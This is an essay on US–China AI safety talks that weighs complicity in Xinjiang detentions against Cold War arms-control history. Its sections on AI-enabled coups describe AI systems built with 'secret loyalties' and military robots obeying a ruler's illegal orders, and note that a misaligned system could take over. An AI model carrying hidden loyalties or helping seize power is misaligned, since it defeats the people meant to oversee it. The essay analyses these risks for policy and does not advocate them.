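Software helps officials in Xinjiang choose whom to detain. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. A police data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform had apparently flagged them all. It flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from her sister's foreign number. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but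 did not allege that any of these people had committed or plotted violence.

Some arrests had little to do with software. An official told Human Rights Watch that local quotas had led officers to detain people almost at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Better software would have made little difference to those arrests, which matters when judging how much a technology supplier contributed.

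### What makes someone complicit

The philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of complicity holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in it, whether or not their part changes the result (Lawson 2011, *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*). Kutz's example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden. So many bombers took part that no single one affected the outcome, but each airman intentionally joined the raid. The principle rules out the excuse that someone else would have done the job anyway.

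Lawson thinks knowing participation should be enough for blame, even without intent. This matters for AI because an engineer who shares a method for blocking weapons recipes does not intend to take part in censorship, but may know that the engineers receiving the method also work on it.

In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) offers a narrower account of how someone can be liable without causing the harm. He imagines a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin and raises far more than he needs. No single donation made the murder possible, yet the donors seem guilty of it. He argues that people can be liable for what others do at their request. American officials who compare safety tests with Chinese officials do not ask anyone to detain Uyghurs, so under this account they would not be liable for the detentions.

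Other philosophers put more weight on cause and effect. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) draws on experience of providing emergency medical care in conflict zones, where aid workers sometimes have to deal with armed groups to reach patients. *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, someone else's wrong. People who commit the wrong together are not merely complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone whose involvement could not have affected the wrong is not complicit, even if the association looks bad.

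Lepora and Goodin treat blame for complicity as a function of four factors. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the wrong itself is. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to something wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, and so is not to blame under the formula. Contribution covers how essential the help was, how directly it led to the wrong and whether the helper could undo it. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds blame, but a helper can be blameworthy without it.

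Because the formula multiplies contribution by the badness of the wrong, a small contribution to mass detention can be worse than a large contribution to petty fraud. Under the formula's second half, a person who shared the wrongdoer's purpose but contributed nothing would be blameworthy, although Lepora and Goodin would not call that person complicit. The second half therefore makes sense only once someone has established a contribution.

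The result is also provisional. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the theory to doctors at fertility clinics that promote unproven treatments. They argue that a complicit doctor owes a meaningful response, such as challenging the practice, reducing her part in it or openly justifying her role. Whether she is to blame overall depends on that response. A government that shared safety methods with Beijing could respond in a similar way by publishing what it had shared and why.

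The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit judges agreements as a whole. In *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) calls a compromise rotten if it "establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation". He thinks a deal can also be rotten because of the partner, as the 1938 Munich agreement was because Hitler signed it, since Nazism rejected the idea of a shared humanity on which morality rests. According to a review in Commonweal, however, he considers compromise with Stalin more acceptable than compromise with Hitler.

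Margalit also says that negotiators should not accept systematic cruelty for longer than a generation in the hope of ending it later, unless nothing else would prevent much worse cruelty. By this standard, the possibility that contact with the West will make China freer in fifty years does not excuse a deal that helps to maintain the camps.

In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) considers what leaders owe after they have done wrong for a good reason. He imagines a newly elected leader who has always condemned torture but orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may have done the right thing and still be guilty of a crime, and that a good politician would accept the guilt. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, reply that if the order was right, the leader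 has nothing to feel guilty about.

Officials cannot decide which agreements to sign from this idea of "dirty hands" alone. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) distinguishes dirty compromises, which leaders should make even though they involve wrongdoing, from rotten ones, which some people think leaders should never make. Walzer's argument is still a reason to distrust a government that describes cooperation with a repressive state as involving no wrongdoing.

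### Three kinds of cooperation

These accounts give different verdicts on different acts, even when the partner is the same government.

| Act | Contribution to abuses | Cleaner alternative | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an incident warning | None, if nobody passes on users' names | None needed | Not complicit |
| Sharing methods for filtering a model's outputs | Probably small, but hard to undo | Comparing test results only | Slightly complicit, sometimes justified |
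| Running a joint laboratory with a surveillance supplier | Continuing, and possibly large | Another partner | Seriously complicit, rarely justified |

Suppose AI agents start attacking hospitals in both countries, and Beijing uses the incident channel to ask Washington for technical details. If Washington replies, the two governments are working together to stop the attack, and the reply doesn't help anyone run the camps in Xinjiang. Some of the officials involved may have a part in abuses. China's internet regulator, for example, oversees political censorship and sent officials to the Geneva talks. Reagle notes that Lepora and Goodin call this kind of association "consorting", which becomes complicity only if it contributes to the wrong. The reply would become complicity if Washington also sent the names of account holders whom the police might then arrest for other reasons.

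Filtering is harder to judge because engineers could use the same method to train a filter to recognise requests for help with dangerous pathogens or questions about Tiananmen. Chinese companies already filter political content, so American advice would probably add little. Kutz would not accept that as an excuse, but his principle would apply only if the Americans meant to take part in censorship. Lepora and Goodin would count even a small contribution, especially because nobody can take a method back once it is known.

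The most serious danger is that a company's records of refused requests might reach the police. Xinjiang officials treated studying the Quran without permission as a reason for detention, so a log of questions about the Quran could help produce another list of detainees like the one from Aksu. American officials could avoid much of this risk by comparing only test results.

A real case close to the joint laboratory arose in June 2018, when the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signed a five-year research agreement with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek* describes planned work on AI, language processing and human–computer interaction. Reuters later reported that in May 2017 an iFlytek subsidiary had announced a cooperation agreement with Xinjiang's prison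 administration. Human rights activists say the authorities can use voice recordings to identify and track people.

Reuters found no evidence that any university had directly helped create iFlytek's technology, or that the universities' research was intended for Xinjiang. MIT ended the agreement in February 2020 without saying why, after reviewing a proposed project under stricter rules for Chinese, Russian and Saudi funding. The Washington Times (2020) quotes Michael Kratsios, then the White House technology chief, praising MIT for "standing up for American values". The US government had already put iFlytek on a trade blacklist that also serves national security, so human rights may not have been the only consideration.

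On this evidence, MIT did not take part in the abuses. Reagle distinguishes consultants who install a biometric database for an oppressive regime, and so commit the wrong with it, from a researcher whose better facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harm. MIT's role was closer to the researcher's. But iFlytek's link to the prisons had been public for a year before MIT signed, so MIT could have known. Ending the agreement did not obviously weaken protection against catastrophic risk, and MIT could study language processing with another partner.

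A laboratory that worked directly on police voice recognition would be much worse, even if it also did useful safety research. The partners would share an aim that included surveillance, which would make them complicit on both Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's.

The objection can also rule out too much. The Human Rights Foundation criticises a Stanford medical imaging project with a Chinese institute that works with China's Ministry of Public Security, because the techniques could be extended to identifying and monitoring people on a large scale. If democracies had to avoid every technique the police might adapt, they could do almost no AI research with China. Lepora and Goodin's approach is more useful here because it is based on how much and how directly a project contributes to abuses, not just on whether anyone could misuse it.

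Complicity is a bigger problem for bargaining across issues than for separate talks. If Washington sold Beijing advanced chips in return for safety commitments, Chinese police might get some of the computing power. It would be worse if Washington promised to stop criticising the camps in return for a safety accord, which might count as a rotten compromise. Margalit (2009) warns in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* against agreeing "even passively" to maintain a cruel regime. Separate talks avoid both problems if neither side makes concessions on other issues in return for cooperation.

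### The scientists' boycott of the Soviet Union

Western scientists faced a similar choice in the late 1970s. In 1978 Soviet courts sentenced Yuri Orlov, a physicist who had founded a human rights group in Moscow, to seven years in a labour camp and then five of exile. They sentenced Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist in the same group, to thirteen years in prison and labour camps. A committee of American scientists formed to support them, and by March 1979 about 2,400 American scientists had pledged to restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union until it released the two men.

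In January 1980 the Soviet authorities banished Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had become the country's best-known dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. The committee took up his case too, and nearly 8,000 scientists from 44 countries eventually joined its boycott. Some refused to visit the Soviet Union, and others stopped hosting Soviet colleagues or working with them.

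The US National Academy of Sciences responded by suspending its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But in 1981 a new committee of the US academy began meeting Soviet scientists to discuss nuclear arms control. Supporters of separation would recommend much the same for AI, with states cutting back ordinary scientific exchange in protest while holding talks on the most serious danger.

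The boycott's effect on the Soviet government is uncertain. The government released Shcharansky in a prisoner exchange in February 1986, let Orlov leave the country that October and allowed Sakharov to return home in December. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and had his own reasons to improve relations with the West. Even if the boycott had freed nobody, someone who objects to complicity would have had a good reason to join it, because the boycotters refused to carry on as normal with institutions that tolerated the persecution of their colleagues.

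Sakharov's views give some support to both sides. In September 1973 he wrote an open letter urging Congress to pass what became the Jackson–Vanik amendment on trade and emigration. He feared that better relations without more openness would strengthen a closed and heavily armed state, and he thought abandoning the amendment would betray people who wanted to leave.

Sakharov took a different approach to nuclear war. In 1980, a few months into his exile, he wrote that war, peace and disarmament needed absolute priority even in the most difficult circumstances. In "The Danger of Thermonuclear War" (1983), an open letter to the American physicist Sidney Drell, he called all-out nuclear war collective suicide and supported arms talks. But he thought the United States might have to build new MX missiles before Moscow would negotiate seriously, and he still believed that lasting security depended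 on human rights and a more open Soviet society.

Sakharov wanted Congress to link trade to rights, but he did not ask the West to delay arms talks until the Soviet government respected rights or ended his exile. His view deserves weight because he was a victim of the government he wanted Washington to negotiate with. However, it does not justify cooperation in general, because one victim cannot consent on behalf of others. The talks he supported also aimed to limit weapons, whereas some AI safety methods might be useful to an authoritarian state's police.

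### The wrong of refusing

Refusing to cooperate can also be wrong. If the US government knew that a runaway AI system was about to shut down Chinese hospitals and said nothing because of China's abuses in Xinjiang, patients who had no part in those abuses would die, and some of them might be Uyghurs. A warning would contribute nothing to the camps, so an official who withheld it would not avoid any complicity by doing so.

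The choice is harder when cooperation brings a small risk of abuse and an uncertain gain in safety. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong may be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Reagle gives the example of aid workers supplying a warlord because other people would starve if they didn't. The aid workers are still complicit, but leaving would be worse.

Sharing an output filter would seldom meet that condition. The officials would need good evidence that the filter made a catastrophe less likely, and that comparing test results would not reduce the risk as much. Without such limits, people could cite catastrophic risk to excuse almost anything. If a disaster would kill ten million people, an exchange that reduced its probability by one in a million would save ten lives on average. Someone could use the same arithmetic to defend selling surveillance software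 to the police, even if the one-in-a-million figure were only a guess.

Margalit sets an even stricter condition, that only preventing much worse cruelty and humiliation can justify a rotten compromise. An accidental pandemic would be neither cruel nor humiliating in his sense, however many people it killed, so his rule would forbid a deal that maintained the camps even if it prevented the pandemic. That is hard to accept, and Margalit himself seemed less certain in 2009 when asked about Iran and North Korea. He said that he had no general answer, but that a deal with a cruel, nuclear-armed regime might be acceptable if its weapons put the other side under coercion.

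Walzer later applied the idea behind dirty hands to a "supreme emergency", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By this he meant a danger that was both extreme and imminent, such as a Nazi victory in 1940. An AI system that was already spreading out of control might qualify, but most of the proposed talks address general, longer-term worries about future models, which would not.

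If governments keep the cooperation narrow, they will rarely have to choose between reducing catastrophic AI risk and aiding repression. The people detained in Xinjiang have as much reason as anyone to want protection from an AI catastrophe, but that gives them no reason to accept measures that help their jailers when others would work as well without doing so.

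## The objection that no list of catastrophic risks is neutral

Critics of a narrow agenda argue that even a list of "shared" dangers is not neutral, because each government can strike out any danger that it poses itself. If people detained in Xinjiang could help choose which AI dangers governments discuss, they might put permanent dictatorship near the top, but the Chinese government would not agree to that. The critics also distrust words such as "safety" and "human control", which can mean different things under different governments, and complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.

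### Permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe

A dictator whose AI systems obeyed every order might cause neither mass death nor a loss of control, but the result might be impossible to undo.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about this danger in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a 2005 preview on the economics site Econlib, he asks whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were bound to end quickly or whether the world was lucky. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks a totalitarian state needs reliable successors to survive, but while freer countries exist, it must either expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. He therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government,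 which would leave no freer rivals.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He admits that the figure involves guesswork, and in a post on Econlib (2008) he says he has never lost a night's sleep over the idea. But he warns people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that unification may be "the greater threat".

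According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, past totalitarian regimes fell to outside forces, resistance at home or a gradual change in values. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could weaken all three. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them, and strikes would then achieve little. The ruler could also use AI to preserve the regime's goals indefinitely. Other countries could still intervene if the ruler controlled only one state, but Davidson and colleagues note that governments might lock in treaties against interference. Beijing's AI proposals already call for respect for different "social systems", so it might well want a promise of non-interference in a safety treaty.

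The scenario depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and on robots that can replace soldiers. Surveillance requires less advanced technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so openly. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome within China. It could be a catastrophe without spreading, because several rival powers could each permanently repress their own people. Amodei wants an international taboo on the worst uses, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity.

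An authoritarian government could not sign a list of catastrophic risks that included dictatorship without condemning its own methods. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that the study did not cover political leaders. Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks two months after Amodei's essay, so harsh words from a company's chief executive have not stopped the talks. An official American demand to list dictatorship would be a much harder test of China's willingness to cooperate.

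The omission also suits Washington. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the possible threats, after the Chinese Communist Party, and compares them to an immune system that could turn on the body. US government agencies can buy data that people have shared with companies and analyse it in bulk, which Amodei wants to ban. American officials are unlikely to want to discuss that with Beijing. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from "nonstate actors" also leaves out misuse by either government.

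Both sides might still want to reduce part of this risk. Davidson and colleagues describe "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. A company's chief executive could have one generation of AI build the same loyalty into the next, until disloyal systems reached the army. Chinese leaders have as much reason as American ones to fear this, and officials from both countries could compare ways of detecting it. That would protect rulers from a coup, but not citizens from a ruler who openly commands the AI.

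### How controls could entrench a ruler

Critics also worry that strong controls on AI could make permanent rule easier. If the two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would need to know who owned large numbers of chips and what they were training. A government could do this most easily by licensing a few projects, or only one, and watching everyone else. Its leaders would then have the country's most powerful AI largely to themselves.

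Davidson and colleagues think a coup is much more likely when one project is far ahead, partly because nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its systems. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". Governments would probably invoke that exception, since they would be centralising in the name of preventing a catastrophe. Amodei sees the same tension in bioterrorism. He thinks AI-assisted attacks could kill millions, but also that overreacting to the threat could lead to a surveillance state.

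This objection is serious for some future treaties but weak against the present talks. The planned incident channel would only carry warnings, which is very far from world government. Public statements did not explain what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A treaty might even make global dictatorship less likely. Davidson and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could let one country dominate the rest of the world, and that whoever seized power in that country would inherit its dominance. A limit that kept any country from getting so far ahead would reduce that danger. The effect would depend largely on whether the treaty capped the size of every project or gave one project a monopoly.

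### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An engineer might use it to describe a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, and a party official might use it to describe a country without organised opposition. China's 2015 National Security Law treats political security as fundamental, and in practice political security includes the Communist Party's hold on power.

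*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese standard for generative AI that covers both dangerous model capabilities and political content. The standard tells companies to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also lists content that violates "core Socialist values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, among the main security risks. Companies must suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. An American official who read only the passage on self-copying models could easily overestimate how much the two governments agree.

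Still, the agreement on loss of control is real. Wasil and Durgin found experts in both countries who feared that AI systems would escape human control. But they looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so we can't tell from their collection how common this fear is.

"Security" is a political word in English too. Xiao observes that the Trump administration's June orders placed AI safety within a national security framework that also covers military uses. Each country has acted against the other's products on security grounds. Washington restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese government database listed a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped its staff from using Claude. Either government may have had good technical reasons, but both also want their own companies to win.

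Officials can avoid much of the problem by naming the specific danger and the test for it, since a laboratory result does not depend on the meaning of *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security". A promise to cooperate on "AI safety" in general is riskier, because Beijing could cite it to defend censorship.

### Which humans have control

Both governments want AI to stay under "human control". In engineering, the term means the opposite of loss of control. It doesn't specify whether the person who can stop a system is a user, an engineer, a judge or a dictator, or whether anyone can remove them from that position.

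Davidson and colleagues give the example of a country that buys military robots in a hurry during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but do not settle which comes first. The robots might then carry out illegal orders and help the leader seize power, while remaining under human control throughout. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, concludes that if AI systems took over a country on someone's orders and handed it to that person, their alignment would have worked.

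Amodei would make control of autonomous weapons accountable by letting judges or a legal review panel switch them off. Davidson and colleagues want rules to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. China could not easily accept either condition, since its courts answer to the Communist Party and its armed forces to the party's leader.

Even so, governments can share an interest in "human control". A system that nobody can stop threatens all of them, and engineers can test whether a shutdown command works without deciding who should give it. The two meanings of the phrase are also linked. The LessWrong commenter argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI and could not easily rely on other people to check it, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over from that person. A ruler who wants to keep control of AI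 therefore has a selfish reason to keep other people involved.

### Harms that drop off the list

Other critics think governments already pay too much attention to catastrophe. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to a call for a pause in AI development by arguing that policy should deal with the present harms caused by companies that build and use AI. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) examines how generative AI affects privacy, equality, free expression and freedom of thought. *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter about research on human extinction, recommends that scholars in that field state their moral assumptions and make their judgements more democratic. A list of catastrophic risks that counts deaths but not lost freedom depends on a moral assumption of this kind.

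Xiao took the three parts of a proposed US–China agenda from the International AI Safety Report, which has a broader list. The report's first full edition, in January 2025, called the categories malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society as a whole). Xiao narrows the first to misuse by "nonstate actors". The table also shows the narrower list from MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings commentary.

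| Risk | Category in the 2025 Report | Xiao | MacCarthy and Schonander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| Biological attacks | Malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Malicious use | Partly, as disinformation | No |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Through tests and incident warnings | Through work on alignment and safe environments |
| Biased decisions | Malfunctions | No | No |
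| Lost jobs | Systemic risks | Yes | No |
| Loss of privacy | Systemic risks | No | No |
| A government using AI to stay in power | No category of its own | No | No |

Both agendas omit bias and privacy, although the Report covers them. They also omit permanent dictatorship, but the Report has no category for that either. Diplomacy with Beijing therefore explains only some of the omissions.

Leaving a harm off the agenda does not necessarily make people care less about it. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe without making them worry less about immediate harms. But the experiments tested public opinion, and a ministry with a small AI staff may still have to choose which problem to work on.

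There are also good reasons to keep some present harms out of the talks. In talks on disinformation, for example, a government that censors its critics would help to decide what counts as false. A short list can limit governments at home too, because a regulator with power over every social harm could more easily punish a company for its politics. In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory tests of powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only on those grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. He proposed separate laws for surveillance and jobs.

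### When an incomplete list is good enough

Supporters of separation can reply that a minimum both sides accept need not be complete. Preventing an engineered pandemic would save people in free and unfree countries alike, so an agreement to do so would be worth having even if the parties disagreed about the reasons for it and it settled nothing else. Amodei, who is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, makes an exception for biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

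The reply fails when a measure against a listed risk increases an unlisted one. Suppose governments make every user of powerful AI register under their real name, and this cuts the chance of a catastrophic attack from 2% to 1% but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 3%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the world is worse off, but officials who consider only the listed risks will record a success. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence.

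Restrictions on downloadable models pose this problem. Terrorists can strip the safeguards from a model they run on their own computers, so a ban could make a biological attack less likely. But citizens can also remove censorship from such a model, which they cannot do with a service that the state supervises. Amodei thinks people facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, and a ban could make that harder. Xiao proposes making the two countries' systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible, which carries a smaller risk of the same kind. A label that shows only that a picture came from AI would help viewers spot a fake. If it also recorded the account that made the picture, the police could use it to trace a political cartoon to its creator.

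Comparing tests for dangerous abilities is much less of a problem, because it gives neither government new information about its citizens or new power over who may use AI. For more ambitious measures, Congress or the courts could examine the effects on unlisted risks before or after Washington agreed. Nobody independent of the Communist Party could do the same in Beijing, so American negotiators would also have to consider what those measures would do to people in China.

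## Linkage and separation in arms control with the Soviet Union

From 1969 to 1991, five American presidents negotiated over nuclear weapons with a one-party state that jailed its critics and stopped most of its citizens from leaving. In some cases the two governments or Congress tied arms control or trade to other disputes, and in others they kept the issues separate. These cases are the closest historical test of the arguments about AI talks, because both sides faced a possible catastrophe and disagreed about political values as deeply as democracies and authoritarian states do now. But the cases are few, and both governments usually had several reasons for what they did.

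### Nixon's linkage, 1969 to 1972

President Richard Nixon started with linkage. On 17 February 1969, four weeks after Nixon took office, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, hinted at a summit. Nixon replied that a summit should depend on progress over the Middle East, Vietnam and arms talks, according to a State Department history in the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985). Malcolm Toon, an American diplomat, thought the Soviets were intrigued by the idea of negotiations but "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

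Moscow soon used linkage too. In spring 1970, the invasion of Cambodia made Nixon unpopular at home, and he began to want a summit for domestic reasons. Dobrynin stalled and raised the Middle East, South-East Asia and a conference on European security. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw these as Soviet conditions for a meeting and later wrote that "they were playing our game of 1969". The Soviets demanded too much to tempt Nixon, but he had lost the advantage of being able to wait.

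In 1971 Kissinger tried a narrower linkage than the one Nixon had announced in 1969. He tied talks on Western access to West Berlin to progress in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and tied SALT to a Soviet freeze on building offensive missiles. The Soviets had wanted to finish a treaty on missile defences first, but in May they agreed to negotiate limits on offensive missiles alongside it. A Berlin agreement followed in September. This linkage was much easier than Nixon's because Moscow controlled what Kissinger was asking for and wanted agreements on both subjects.

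Nixon's opening to China may have mattered more. Kissinger visited Beijing secretly in July 1971, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, invited Nixon to Moscow the next month. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that by then Moscow wanted a summit at least as much as Washington did. He thought this was partly because of China and partly because Soviet commanders hoped arms limits would give them time to catch up technologically.

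Nixon and Kissinger abandoned linkage in its hardest test, Vietnam. North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union supplied, launched a major offensive in March 1972. Kissinger went to Moscow in April with orders from Nixon not to discuss other subjects if the talks on Vietnam went badly. They did, but Kissinger discussed missiles anyway, and Brezhnev accepted the five-year freeze that the Americans wanted. Nixon was angry but kept the result.

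On 8 May Nixon announced that American forces would bomb the Hanoi and Haiphong area and mine Haiphong harbour, North Vietnam's main port. Kissinger expected Brezhnev to cancel the summit, and suggested that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation. John Connally, the treasury secretary, talked both men out of it. The summit opened on 22 May, and Brezhnev told Nixon that it had not been easy for him to go ahead.

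The two leaders signed a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, known together as SALT I. Their governments also signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which the two navies had negotiated almost entirely by themselves. Neither government delayed the missile agreements until there was peace in Vietnam. This is good evidence that rivals can keep arms talks separate from a war in which one is fighting the other's ally, at least when both badly want the agreement.

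The private channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin had survived other crises too. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls that in September 1970 Soviet forces were manning air defences along the Suez Canal while a Soviet submarine base was under construction in Cuba. But Kissinger had good reason to make his diplomacy look successful, and the State Department's historians relied heavily on his memoirs because they did not have access to the presidential papers.

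### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

Kissinger planned to settle trade last because he saw most economic deals as favours to the Soviets, but Congress soon attached its own condition to trade.

In August 1972 the Soviet government introduced a "diploma tax", which made emigrants repay the cost of their education before they left. It fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel, and some would have had to pay more than ten years' salary. That October the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. Moscow would repay $722 million of its wartime debt, and Nixon would ask Congress to grant the Soviet Union "most-favoured-nation" status, so that its goods would face the same tariffs as those of most other trading partners.

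Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny that status to any "nonmarket economy" that refused its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal tax to do so. Such a country would also lose American government credits and guarantees. A later addition let the president, if he had assurances about emigration, waive the restrictions for 18 months and then for a year at a time if Congress agreed. Korey's *Jackson-Vanik* is a detailed and sympathetic history of the amendment by a participant in the American Jewish organisations' discussions at the time.

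The threat of the amendment changed Soviet policy before it became law. The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* describes a closed session of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, on 20 March 1973, five days after Jackson formally introduced his proposal. Brezhnev cited the amendment and argued for letting Jews leave more freely. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, defended the tax and warned that repealing it would look like appeasing the United States. As a compromise, they kept the tax in law but stopped collecting it.

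Nixon opposed the amendment and preferred private persuasion. In April 1973 he told Jewish leaders that making the Soviets back down publicly by passing it "would seriously jeopardize" his planned meetings with them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the conversation. When Brezhnev came to the United States in June and signed an understanding on preventing nuclear war, 77 of the 100 senators were sponsoring the amendment but neither house had voted on it, so the visit did not test Nixon's warning.

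In 1974 Kissinger, by then secretary of state, carried offers between the senators and Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, suggested 45,000 emigrants a year and the senators suggested 75,000. On 18 October Jackson announced a "benchmark" of 60,000. Eight days later Gromyko handed Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had given any assurances. Kissinger did not show it to the Senate, and in December he testified that Soviet leaders had given assurances.

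Meanwhile, Congress was cutting what Moscow would receive in return. Senator Adlai Stevenson III's amendment to a different bill limited credits from the US Export-Import Bank to $300 million over four years. The Soviets had wanted more than $1 billion over three years.

On 18 December the Soviet news agency Tass published Gromyko's letter while Dobrynin and Kissinger met for breakfast. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin, 'Record of a Conversation'*, Dobrynin (1974) reports complaining about interference in Soviet affairs and the limit on credits. Kissinger, who had not known about the limit, telephoned his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, and shouted at him for not reporting it. Kissinger then urged President Gerald Ford to threaten a veto, but Congress passed both bills within two days. Ford signed the trade law on 3 January 1975, and later that month Moscow rejected the 1972 trade agreement.

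Korey blames the Soviet rejection on the limit on credits. Dobrynin's record supports him in part, but Gromyko had objected to the supposed assurances in October, before Congress had settled the limit. The two grievances probably reinforced each other. Moscow would have had to make the same public concession about its own citizens even though Congress had cut the reward.

The arms talks continued. Dobrynin and Kissinger spent the rest of that breakfast on European security and the Middle East. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the following weeks quotes a letter of 9 January in which Ford promised Brezhnev continued cooperation. The *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), published by the Atomic Archive, scheduled arms negotiations to resume in Geneva that month. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ford Reported Determined to Pursue Detente with USSR*, Ford's spokesman said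 the trade dispute would not harm other parts of détente (the easing of relations with Moscow). Ford and Brezhnev signed the Helsinki Final Act in August.

Even so, Ford could not finish a second SALT treaty. Negotiators could not agree on how to count American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. Détente was also becoming a liability at home. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the diplomatic papers of those years says the struggle over détente influenced the 1976 presidential campaign.

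### What moved the emigration figures

Both supporters and critics of Jackson–Vanik cite the number of Jews who left the Soviet Union. Most of the figures below come from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* and its later report, *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 as More Go to Israel*. The rounded figures for 1971 to 1974 come from a paper in the Reagan Library. According to that paper, the statistics vary widely.

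| Year | Jews leaving | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 14,300 | Brezhnev relaxes emigration limits |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Moscow summit; diploma tax |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Moscow stops collecting the tax |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress passes Jackson–Vanik in December |
| 1975 | 13,221 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | About 14,000 | US election campaign over détente |
| 1977 | 16,736 | Failed Vance mission on arms |
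| 1978 | Nearly 29,000 | Talks on SALT II and trade |
| 1979 | 51,320 | SALT II signed in June; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 21,471 | US grain embargo and Olympic boycott |
| 1981 | 9,447 | Reagan takes office |
| 1982 | 2,688 | Brezhnev dies |
| 1983 | About 1,300 | Soviet negotiators leave the missile talks |
| 1984 | 896 | No nuclear arms talks |
| 1985 | 1,140 | Gorbachev takes power; talks resume |
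| 1986 | 914 | Reykjavik summit |
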